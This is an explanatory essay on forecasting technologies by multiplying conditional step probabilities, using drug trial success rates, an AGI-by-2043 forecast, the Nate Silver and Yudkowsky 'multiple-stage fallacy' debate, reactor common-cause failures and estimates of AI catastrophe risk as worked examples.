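Drug development is one of the few fields where forecasters can look up conditional probabilities for each step. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before a company asks regulators to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works for a given disease, and Phase III tests it in larger groups. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the success rate for each step across 10,954 development programmes (each one drug for one disease) between 2014 and 2023.

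| Stage | Chance of passing, given that the drug reached it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 13.2% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Success rates differ widely from the average by disease area. Drugs for blood diseases had a 19.1% chance of approval from Phase I, compared with 4.5% for respiratory drugs. The rates also change over time. The overall rate was 10.4% in a well-known 2014 analysis. Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies began to look for signs of effectiveness earlier and drop weak drugs sooner. The success rate for one stage can therefore fall because failures happen earlier, even if drugs are no harder to make.

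Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before. Among small companies, programmes that used AI passed Phase I 75% of the time in the latest three-year window, and their Phase II rate was similar to that of comparable programmes without AI. Replacing the table's 47.3% Phase I rate with 75% would raise the overall chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. But the group was small, and too few of its drugs had finished Phase III for a meaningful comparison.

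Even with data this good, the method of calculation can change the estimate twofold. Using records from 2000 to 2015, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, got a success rate of 6.9% by multiplying separate phase rates and 13.8% by following each programme from Phase I onward. The difference came from missing records. If a database shows a drug in Phase I and Phase III but not in Phase II, the drug almost certainly passed Phase II, yet the usual calculation leaves that success out. The second method counts it. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also list bias in phase-to-phase calculations among the limitations of earlier work.

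Most unsolved technical problems have no table of past failure rates. Such tables exist for drugs because regulators put thousands of them through much the same stages, and researchers have long kept count. *Need for NAMs*, a review of drug failures, found 25 publications with failure rates for drugs entering trials from 1963 onward. Nobody has a record of thousands of attempts to find a cheap feed for animal cells, with agreed stages and a date for each failure. Many failed attempts at a technical problem leave no public trace, and researchers may return to an abandoned approach decades later.

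Drug data are also a poor substitute for the missing table. The 6.7% applies to drugs that have reached Phase I, so somebody has already found a molecule worth testing in people. For many steps in a technology forecast, nobody has yet found an approach worth testing.

### Comparing a requirement with a trend

Some steps depend on a measurable quantity, such as a cost. The forecaster estimates the level the technology needs, projects the current trend to the deadline, and judges how likely the quantity is to reach that level in time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method for the lowest probability in their forecast, a 16% chance that running AGI will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043.

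Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the human brain as a guide to how much computing power AGI would need. They estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ floating point operations per second (FLOPS), where each operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication. AGI might need far less, since evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have, or far more, since early versions of a technology are usually inefficient. They therefore put an 80% probability on AGI needing between one ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power and 10,000 times as much.

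They estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expect at most about a 100-fold improvement within 15 years. They think the physics of semiconductors limits further energy savings, and transistors have no real successor. They doubt that AI will speed up hardware progress much.

AGI can therefore meet the cost limit only if it needs about 1,000 times (three orders of magnitude) less computation than the brain estimate. A simple reconstruction gives about a 17% chance of this, close to the 16% they got by combining the two distributions. The reconstruction assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the brain estimate, with 80% of its area within four orders of magnitude of the centre.

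In the same reconstruction, the probability would still be about 5% with no hardware progress at all, because the curve is so wide. Moving the curve's centre down by one order of magnitude would raise the probability to 26%, and moving it down by three would raise it to 50%. That last change alone would raise the forecast for AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 1.2%.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to using the brain in this way. He read the essay as implying that every signal crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, was equivalent to between one and ten million floating point operations. On that estimate, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, should have performed like a brain with about 1,000 neurons, and matching the part of the brain that handles vision should have needed millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used. Yet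 programs already equalled people on a range of visual tasks. Christiano also thought that software commonly became a thousand times more efficient over twenty years. He later acknowledged that the essay allowed for AGI much more efficient than the brain.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not believe that AI had to simulate neurons precisely, or that GPT-3 was comparable to 1,000 neurons. They agreed that AI was already far better than people at some tasks, but expected the first AGI systems to be expensive and uneven, as early versions of a technology usually are.

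The reply removes some of the stranger implications, but it gives little reason to keep the curve centred on the brain estimate. Christiano's examples suggest that the centre should be lower. It is harder to say how much lower, because the examples concern tasks that computers have done well, while the cost limit applies to nearly all valuable tasks. If a few essential tasks need far more computation than the rest, the fact that image recognition needs little is weak evidence about them. Christiano's evidence supports a probability well above 16%, but not close to certainty.

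The price of work that AI already does is a more direct test than the brain or the chip trend. If a task takes a person four hours, a system that meets the limit must do it for less than $100, including the cost of failed attempts. Falling prices for such tasks would be a reason to move the centre of the curve down. But these prices exist only for tasks that AI can do, so a forecaster still has to guess the cost of the others.

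Calculations like this can look more precise than they are. The answer here depends mostly on the centre and width of a curve, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they are very uncertain about the quantity the curve represents.

### Expert judgement

For many steps, the probability is just an expert's judgment. Experts can consider details that base rates leave out, such as a promising lab result. But readers can't see how the expert arrived at the number, and experts have an unimpressive record of predicting technology.

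Kahn and Wiener are the clearest case of overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of their 100 predictions, roughly twice the share that came true. Muehlhauser concluded that their phrase "very likely" probably didn't mean something weaker, because the book separately listed 25 less likely innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would accept bets at anything from five to one against to five to one in favour. Those odds cover probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the main list should have been above 83%. Muehlhauser notes that untrained people do better on general knowledge questions, where they are typically right 70–80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

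Knowing more about a subject may not make forecasts about it much more accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so pessimistic experts aren't necessarily more reliable.

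Experts are also sometimes too pessimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but gives wireless telephony and computers as successes that surprised even some of their developers. Judging by Kahn and Wiener's whole list, roughly halving a confident expert's probability would correct for the usual optimism, but it would have made their forecasts much worse in computers and communication, where about 80% of their predictions came true.

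### No known obstacle and no known method

Experts often justify a high probability by saying that they know of no obstacle, and a low one by saying that nobody knows a method. Both can be true of the same problem. Before May 2026, mathematicians knew of no obstacle to settling the unit distance conjecture, but nobody had settled it in 80 years.

A problem has no known obstacle if, as far as anyone knows, solving it would not violate a law of nature or a proven limit. That is a good reason to give the step a probability above zero, but not a reason to expect success by any particular date. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of a solution by 2040 because nothing rules it out has not considered how fast such problems get solved.

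The lack of a known method does affect estimates of when a problem will be solved, because nobody can yet describe an approach and expect it to work. The forecaster therefore has no trend to extend and no stages to count. The natural starting points are base rates for open problems and Davidson's priors, which usually give low, though not always tiny, probabilities for a deadline ten years away. Progress in the field can justify a much higher figure, such as the 60% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to the algorithms for AGI. Sanders explained that they went no higher because twenty years is a short time and AI scientists have often been overconfident. He considered figures above 60% reasonable but could not justify anything near 100%.

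Running costs are a different kind of problem. Engineers know how to make chips cheaper and more efficient, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name a physical limit that may stop them before chips are cheap and efficient enough. Forecasters can use measurements to debate that limit, which they can't do for a method that nobody has thought of.

The probability of solving a problem should rise once someone has a candidate method, but perhaps by less than the announcement of the method suggests. Every drug that enters Phase I is a candidate method supported by laboratory evidence, yet according to figures from Chancellor and from Wong and colleagues, 86% to 93% of these drugs are never approved for the disease in question.

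## When the breakthroughs depend on one another

Because the chain rule uses conditional probabilities, a forecaster who has estimated each problem separately has to reconsider every estimate after the first. The remaining problems are usually more likely to be solved if the earlier ones have been. For instance, if somebody has found a cheap way to feed animal cells by 2036, cell biology has probably advanced faster than most people expected, which would also help with growing the cells in large tanks.

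People tend to leave the later probabilities too low because they suppose that an earlier breakthrough has happened but don't revise their other beliefs. For example, someone may be pessimistic about cultured meat partly because she believes the field is short of money. When she supposes that someone has solved the feed problem, she may not ask whether she was wrong about the money.

### Five steps in a fast or a slow world

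Suppose a technology needs five steps by 2040 and a forecaster gives each a 30% chance. If the steps are independent, the probability of all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

Now suppose she is unsure how quickly the whole field will move, and thinks a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. Each step has a 55% chance in the fast world and a 5% chance in the slow one, so her overall estimate for each step is still 30%. But the probability that all five succeed is 5.0% in the fast world and almost zero in the slow one, which averages to 2.5%, about ten times the first answer.

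| Step | Chance that the world is fast, given the earlier successes | Chance of this step | Product so far | Product if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 92% | 51% | 15% | 9% |
| Third | 99% | 55% | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 55% | 4.6% | 0.81% |
| Fifth | over 99.9% | 55% | 2.5% | 0.24% |

After four successes, the forecaster should give the fifth step a 55% chance, up from 30% at the start. Most of that increase comes from the first success, which is eleven times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one and so moves the odds of a fast world from even to 11 to 1.

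If she raises each of the last four steps only to 40%, because 55% feels too generous for an unsolved problem, she gets 0.77%, less than a third of the right answer. The size of the correction depends on how different the two worlds are. With 40% per step in the fast world and 20% in the slow one, the answer is 0.53%, only about twice what she would get by treating the steps as independent.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gave an extreme example of dependent steps. A jar holds jelly beans that are all the same color, with red, green and blue equally likely. The probability of drawing 100 blue beans is one third, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying one third by itself 100 times treats the draws as independent and gives practically zero. Five steps with a 30% chance each could likewise have a joint probability anywhere from zero,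 if they can't all succeed, to 30%, if they always succeed or fail together.

With the two-world method, a forecaster doesn't have to judge the conditional probabilities directly. She describes a few ways the world might go, multiplies the step probabilities within each, and then averages the products. If she averaged the step probabilities first and then multiplied, she would get 0.24% again.

### What makes steps succeed together

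Funding is the most obvious common cause. A breakthrough attracts investors who pay for work on the remaining problems, and a recession can cut funding for all of them at once. A shared tool can also help solve several problems. Better gene editing, for example, might produce animal cells that live on cheaper feed and cells that survive in bigger tanks.

Progress on one step can reduce what another step requires. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are prone to error, and it needs many extra qubits to correct the errors. If engineers make the qubits more reliable, the computer can work with fewer of them.

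The general speed of research affects almost every step on a list, and AI that does research could raise it in many fields together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect robotics to speed up once AGI algorithms exist, and they list acceleration by AI as one of their main uncertainties about the expansion of chips and power. They expect AI to help much less with chip efficiency, so a common cause can raise the probability of some steps more than others.

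Steps can also depend on the same unknown fact. For example, the cost of running AGI and whether there are enough chips for it both depend on how much computation it requires. If AGI turns out to be cheap to run by 2043, it probably needs far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for the brain, going by their figures. Their 46% for chips and power should therefore be the probability given that AGI is cheap to run.

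Success at the algorithms step is also evidence about how much computation AGI needs. Researchers would struggle to develop and test an algorithm that no computer could run, so their success would make the very highest requirements less likely. If it ruled out anything above 100 times the brain estimate, the chance of meeting the cost limit in the bell-curve reconstruction of the running-cost step would rise from about 17% to 23%. Unless the published 16% already allows for this, the correction would raise the AGI forecast from 0.4% to a little over 0.5%.

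### Common-cause failure in nuclear reactors

Engineers who study reactor accidents multiply probabilities in the same way, but for failures instead of successes. A reactor has several pumps that can cool its core, and the core loses cooling only if they all fail. Multiplying their failure rates gives a tiny number. That number is too low if the pumps share a power supply, a design flaw or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on each. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor.

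Risk analysts therefore had to add common-cause failures to their models. The simplest way is the beta-factor method, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called beta (β), comes from a cause that disables all the similar components together. If each of *n* pumps fails on demand with probability *q*, then:

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million demands. With a beta of 10%, the common cause alone makes both fail about once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001), a hundred times as often. A third pump would lower the independent figure to one in a billion, but the corrected figure would stay at about one in 10,000. Once a common cause dominates, adding more factors to the product hardly changes the real risk.

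By the same reasoning, the probability that all the steps succeed is at least as high as the probability of a single development that would bring them all about. Someone who sees a 1% chance that people will use AI to solve all five remaining problems by 2040 can't consistently give the technology less than 1%, even if multiplying the separate estimates gives 0.24%.

Reactor analysts can estimate beta from years of records of pumps, valves and generators, including times when several failed together. Technology forecasters can borrow the method's structure, but they lack such records and have to guess how strong the common cause is.

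### Nate Silver's six stages

The argument that gave the multiple-stage fallacy its name began with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of surviving each one. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination.

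By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. If he had a 50% chance of passing each of the other two, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 75%. Yudkowsky suggested that the market price corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence if they had been stated in advance.

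Yudkowsky thought that Silver had probably used unconditional probabilities, picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring instead of a Trump who had already won in the early states. Yudkowsky added that even people who know to use conditional probabilities adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one does. The same post also attacked a forecast by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

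Yudkowsky also blamed the reluctance to use high probabilities, which gives a motivated sceptic a reason to list more stages. The third error was ignoring other ways of reaching a stage, though he did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. The first two errors make each other worse. When steps depend heavily on one another, the correct conditional probabilities for the later ones can be close to 100%, and cautious people avoid such high figures.

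Silver attributed the mistake to causes other than multiplying probabilities. In May 2016 he wrote that his team had not merely been unlucky, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* lists his reasons. The early forecasts did not come from a statistical model, which he thought might be most of the problem. He also thought the history of nominations suggested that Trump was an underdog, but was too short to justify so low a number. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) adds that the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, and that Silver regretted presenting "subjective odds" as percentages.

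Silver's post-mortem also offered a better starting figure, 10% to 12%. According to a reader's comment under a blog post by Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who also forecasts elections, Silver had compared Trump with six to eight earlier candidates, all of whom lost. Laplace's rule of succession gives 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight, almost exactly Silver's range. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, thought the new figure was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that Silver would have published it if Trump had lost.

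For six stages to give 10% to 12%, they have to average about 70% each. So by his own later reckoning, Silver's estimate was five or six times too low, and a difference of 20 percentage points per stage accounts for the error. Nobody can tell from the published numbers, or from a single upset, how much of that difference came from neglecting dependence and how much from underrating Trump.

There is better evidence that a list of stages can make a forecaster slow to update. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang argued that FiveThirtyEight had committed itself to the wrong path with its six stages, while observers could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. Morris reports that Silver revised his forecast and gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance in early January. That was higher than his stages implied, because Iowa had not yet voted and at least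 four stages remained, and a 50% chance of passing each of four gives 6%. But it was still far too low if Wang is right that Trump's nomination was nearly inevitable a month later.

### Replies to the multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky called this way of forecasting "a doomed methodology" and concluded that people should stop using it. But the formula it uses, the chain rule, is a theorem. One LessWrong commenter proposed the name "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the formula is false, while agreeing with Yudkowsky that people often put the wrong numbers into it.

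Kaufman defended his use of the method. Yudkowsky had called his forecast for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman answered that all his probabilities had been conditional. The collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the company storing the bodies are plainly connected, so he had estimated the chance that the company fails given that society survives. He had also thought it unlikely that simulating a person would be too expensive, because a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had passed a threshold he set beforehand.

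He conceded that his first version contained so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons, which he later corrected. He also agreed that nobody can fully imagine having seen several surprising successes, and he thought this was a real reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

Kaufman's more important objection was that two examples, one of them disputed, are weak evidence of how the method usually performs. He asked for more, whether successes or failures, and offered one himself. Businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who pass each stage, and he considers the results much better than guesses at the overall rate. The example is fair, but it favours his case because a business measures each stage using only the visitors who reached it, which makes the figures conditional automatically.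 Success rates for the stages of drug trials are conditional for the same reason. A forecaster of unsolved problems has to estimate the conditional probabilities in her head, and Yudkowsky expects the error to occur at that step.

In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, the user AronT claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers, but acknowledges having seen no good empirical evidence for this. One commenter used the same method to criticize the AGI forecast of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The commenter gave a forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, then multiplied these to get an 8% chance that the model was sound.

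Forecasters who abandoned multiplication would also have to rely on their unaided judgement of the overall probability, which was too high in the experiments with marbles and spinners. Nobody has compared the two methods on a large set of real technologies. Until someone does, it makes sense to use Yudkowsky's criticism as a check on each step's probability. A forecaster can ask how likely she would think the fifth step was if she learned in 2038 that the first four had succeeded.

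### Correlated estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers

The AronT post takes its evidence from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. The product was about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate above 10%. The same arithmetic applies to an invention that needs several breakthroughs. Carlsmith warns in the report that adding premises may lower the result.

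About a dozen reviewers gave their own probabilities for the premises, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. AronT calculated that the estimates for different premises tended to be positively correlated across reviewers. For example, reviewers who thought it would be hard to make AI safe also tended to think that unsafe AI would succeed in taking over. AronT attributes this to general beliefs, such as an expectation of sudden jumps in technology, that influence several answers at once.

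The post's author says that readers should put almost no trust in the statistical result. The correlations are not independent of one another, and the author had to leave out one reviewer and fit another's answers into different premises. The author was 75% confident that the claims were largely correct.

Two of the reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Eli Lifland, show what shared beliefs do to a product.

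| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is feasible by 2070 | 25% | 65% | 45% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Making it safe is hard | 40% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Some systems cause very costly failures | 65% | 90% | 77.5% |
| AI disempowers humanity | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| This amounts to a catastrophe | 50% | 95% | 72.5% |
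| All six | 0.5% | 30% | 6% |

Someone who thinks the two men are equally likely to be right should average their final answers, which gives 15%. Averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying gives only 6%, because it ignores that Lifland's probability is higher for every premise. Their two sets of beliefs are analogous to the fast and slow worlds.

A larger group produced a similar gap in 2023, when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole scenario was 1%. Some of that fivefold difference may come from using medians, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. The gap therefore doesn't prove that individual forecasters contradicted themselves.

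Correlation across reviewers does not show that the events depend on one another, since some reviewers may simply be gloomier than others about everything. But the correlation still matters to a forecaster who knows that she disagrees with well-informed people. AronT compares her to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if she had a different reason for each trade. Likewise, a sceptic who imagines the first three breakthroughs arriving on time should give more weight to the optimists who predicted them, even if she can't find a mistake in her own reasoning about the fourth.

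### When success makes later steps less likely

Dependence can also lower the product of the probabilities, as the risks of war and regulation do in the AGI forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list changes that raise the product as well as changes that lower it.

| Factor, assuming a world on its way to AGI | Effect on the chance of AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Faster construction of chip factories and power stations | Raises it |
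| Cheaper and more efficient chips | Raises it |
| Lower risk from natural pandemics | Raises it |
| Higher risk from engineered pandemics | Lowers it |
| Higher risk of disruptive regulation | Lowers it |
| Higher risk of war | Lowers it |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give some weight to the possibility that an intelligent but still expensive AGI would advise people to slow down. For steps like these, using unconditional probabilities would make the forecast too high. Suppose a forecaster normally puts the chance of avoiding derailment at 85% each for regulation and war, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put each at 70% in a world close to AGI. Using her figures would raise the product from 0.40% to 0.59%.

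Milder conflicts are possible in other fields. Two problems may compete for the same engineers, or investors may settle for a modest early product and stop funding the harder version. Still, a technology that needs several scientific breakthroughs will usually have more positive connections than negative ones, because money, tools and talent help with most of the breakthroughs. Negative connections matter more in a forecast that also includes political steps.

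The list answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders clearly considered conditioning. It doesn't show that they adjusted their probabilities enough. A critic could accept that they had already raised their estimate for chips and power to 46%, and still believe that the expansion would have an 80% chance in a world with working AGI algorithms, fast training and low running costs.

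### Asking for conditional probabilities

Forecasters seldom state conditional probabilities unless asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, developed an interview method for eliciting them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a conditional tree as a simple diagram in which each node is a possible event and each link shows how much that event would raise or lower the probability of what follows.

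The researchers used the method to study whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. For each event, the person also gave the new probability if it happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

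Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much the forecasters could expect to learn from the answer to each question. An event scores highly only if it is reasonably likely and would also change the forecasters' beliefs about extinction.

The team compared 13 of its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the team's were nine times as informative on average, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 40. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response,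 would be expected to remove only about 6% of the uncertainty over extinction.

The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The sample was small, some forecasters spent no more than a minute on a question, and the scores depend entirely on forecasters' predictions of their own future beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues showed that interviews can find events that forecasters consider informative, but not that the conditional probabilities are accurate.

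A tree is useful for a list of breakthroughs because the forecaster has to give two probabilities for a later step, one if the earlier step succeeds and one if it fails. Their average, weighted by the chances of success and failure, must equal the unconditional forecast. In the two-world example, the second step has a 51% chance if the first succeeds and 21% if it fails, and 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 21% is 30%. A forecaster who gives 30% in both cases is treating the steps as unrelated. She may notice that she doesn't believe this when she has to say what she would learn about the second step if the first failed.

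When their questions begin to resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues propose to check whether forecasters change their forecasts as much as they said they would. If forecasters change them more than they predicted after an event happens, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that people underestimate how much a success should change their minds.

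## When a step can be skipped or replaced

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of a series of steps gives the probability of reaching the technology by that one route. If the technology could also arrive without one of the steps, a forecast based on that calculation will be too low, even if every conditional probability is right.

A forecaster can test whether a step is necessary by asking whether the technology could still arrive by the deadline if that step failed. If nobody learns to keep very large tanks sterile by 2036, for example, producers might still grow meat in thousands of small tanks, at a higher cost. Large sterile tanks could therefore be necessary for selling 100,000 tonnes at under $10 per kilogram, but not if the forecast sets no price limit.

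She doesn't have to be sure of the answer. If the step has probability *p*, and *r* is the chance of managing without it when it fails, the figure that belongs in the chain is:

P(step succeeds or proves unnecessary) = p + (1 − p) × r

A step with a 60% chance of success and a 25% chance of being dispensable if it fails should therefore go in at 70%.

### How much an alternative adds

Suppose a technology needs four independent steps, A, B, C and D, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 6.25%. Now suppose that an independent method, with a 20% chance of working, could replace C and D together. C and D have a 25% chance of both succeeding, so the chance that either they or the new method works is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40%. A and B are still necessary and also have a 25% chance of both succeeding, so the technology's overall chance is 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%.

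The effect of the same 20% method depends on how much of the list it bypasses.

| What the alternative replaces | Probability of the technology |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25% |
| D | 7.5% |
| C and D | 10% |
| B, C and D | 15% |
| All four steps | 25% |

A forecaster who looks for overlooked routes to a technology should start with those that avoid most of the required breakthroughs, because replacing a single step changes the probability much less.

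These figures assume that the alternative is independent of the steps it replaces. If it shares a common cause with C and D, such as funding, it may work only when they would have worked anyway, in which case it would not raise the overall probability. If it works only when C or D fails, the overall probability rises from 10% to 11.25%.

Reliability engineers apply a formal version of this idea to failures. They draw fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to the component failures that could cause it. Lecture slides from the University of Nottingham define a minimal cut set as a necessary and sufficient list of component failures that brings the system down. In one example, the system fails if components B and D both fail, or if A, B and C all fail.

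A technology may have two possible routes, one that needs steps B and D and another that needs A, B and C. Only B is necessary, because it is the only step on both routes. If the four steps are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, the technology has a 31.25% chance of arriving. Multiplying the chances of all four steps would give 6.25%, a fifth of the correct figure.

### Surplus and shortfall

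Some steps can also succeed or fail by degrees, so a surplus on one may make up for a shortfall on another. This was Paul Christiano's main objection to the structure of the ten-step AGI forecast. He compared the forecast to giving a 1/32 chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its mean, because each of the five has to be above its own mean.

A normally distributed quantity follows a bell curve, so it is above its mean half the time. Five independent quantities of this kind are all above their means 1 time in 32, or 3.1%. But their sum is above its mean half the time, because a large surplus in one can make up for small shortfalls in several others.

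The error is even bigger when the targets are ambitious. Suppose each of the five quantities has only a 16% chance of reaching its target, which puts the target one standard deviation above the mean. The chance that all five reach their targets is about 0.01%, but the chance that their sum reaches the total of the five targets is about 1.3%. A forecaster who requires all five when only the total matters would therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of more than 100.

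Costs are often products of several factors, so a larger improvement in one factor can make up for a smaller improvement in another. The cost of running an AI for an hour, for example, is roughly the computation it needs times the price of computation. If that cost has to fall 10,000-fold, a forecaster might require 100-fold improvements in both algorithms and chips, but a 1,000-fold improvement in algorithms and a tenfold improvement in chips would also be enough.

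Not every shortfall can be offset this way. Cheaper feed could offset the cost of more expensive hygiene if the target for cultured meat is a price, but it can't make a tank contaminated with bacteria usable.

### Christiano and Sanders on the ten steps

Christiano said he could not put a probability on several of the ten steps because each depended on how the others turned out. The number of chips and the quality of robots needed both depend on how good the algorithms are. He argued that very capable AI might do physical work with existing robot bodies, while human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies and weak AI would need bodies far better than ours. He wanted forecasters to estimate these quantities and then judge whether they were good enough in combination.

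Sanders replied that existing robots could not do most human jobs even if human-level AGI controlled them. He pointed out that plenty of people would operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, but hardly anyone hires them to do it. This is good evidence that human intelligence isn't enough to make current robots useful. It is weaker evidence about AI much more capable than a person, which was the case Christiano had in mind.

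On the bell curves, Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not hold the view Christiano described, and that their framework multiplies conditional probabilities. Christiano said the same objection applied to those, and he was right about his own example. If the five quantities are independent, learning that four are above their means still leaves a 50% chance that the fifth is too, so the conditional probabilities also multiply to 1/32. That is the correct probability that all five are above their means, but it is a mistake to require all five.

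Conditional probabilities help if the later targets move. Sanders said that for chips, he and Allyn-Feuer had averaged over a wide range of computing needs, so fewer chips would be enough if algorithms became more efficient. In the bell-curve example, moving the targets is like checking after each quantity whether the running total is still above its mean. The chance of passing all five checks is about 25%, much higher than 3.1% but still half the correct 50%.

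The missing cases are those in which a surplus at a later step makes up for a shortfall at an earlier one. Sanders's algorithms step requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. Algorithms that need more computation than now seems realistic appear to fail this step, even if chips later become plentiful enough to supply it. The running-cost step has less of this problem because it covers software and hardware together.

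Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose generic steps, which addresses the objection that a forecast may depend on one particular design. A generic step can still be unnecessary, and they suggest that anyone who thinks one is should set its probability to 100%.

One critic thought that faster learning and a massive expansion of chip production were unnecessary. Sanders answered that neither was guaranteed, so both should have a probability. But even a very uncertain step doesn't belong on the list if the technology can be built without it.

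Sanders's argument about the timing of the learning step was stronger. Christiano had noted that people learn most physical skills within ten years, while the forecast allowed twenty. Sanders agreed that slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI algorithms already existed, but he argued that if they arrived in 2038, an AI would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. By this reasoning, fast learning is necessary only if the algorithms come late, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders dropped the step when they applied their framework to 2100.

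Dropping steps doesn't by itself raise the forecast to the optimists' level. Without the learning step, the forecast for 2043 rises from 0.4% to 1.0%. Also dropping the expansion of chips and power raises it to 2.2%. Dropping robots too raises it to 3.6%, but that would be hard to justify under a definition that includes plumbing. Reaching Beckstead's 20% would still require higher probabilities for the remaining steps, or a model that lets surpluses offset shortfalls.

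Christiano also objected to the derailment steps, because a war would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. Sanders replied that the 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI *beyond 2043*. He thought most wars would not, but he expected AGI, if it came at all, to come near the end of the period, when even a short delay could push it past the deadline. This answers the objection, because AGI by 2043 requires, by definition, that no war delay it past that year.

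However, the list leaves out developments that would speed AGI up. Christiano said that it should include them, and that the 70% was really just the amount by which thinking about war should lower the forecast. Even a war could speed AGI up. Another commenter guessed a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely.

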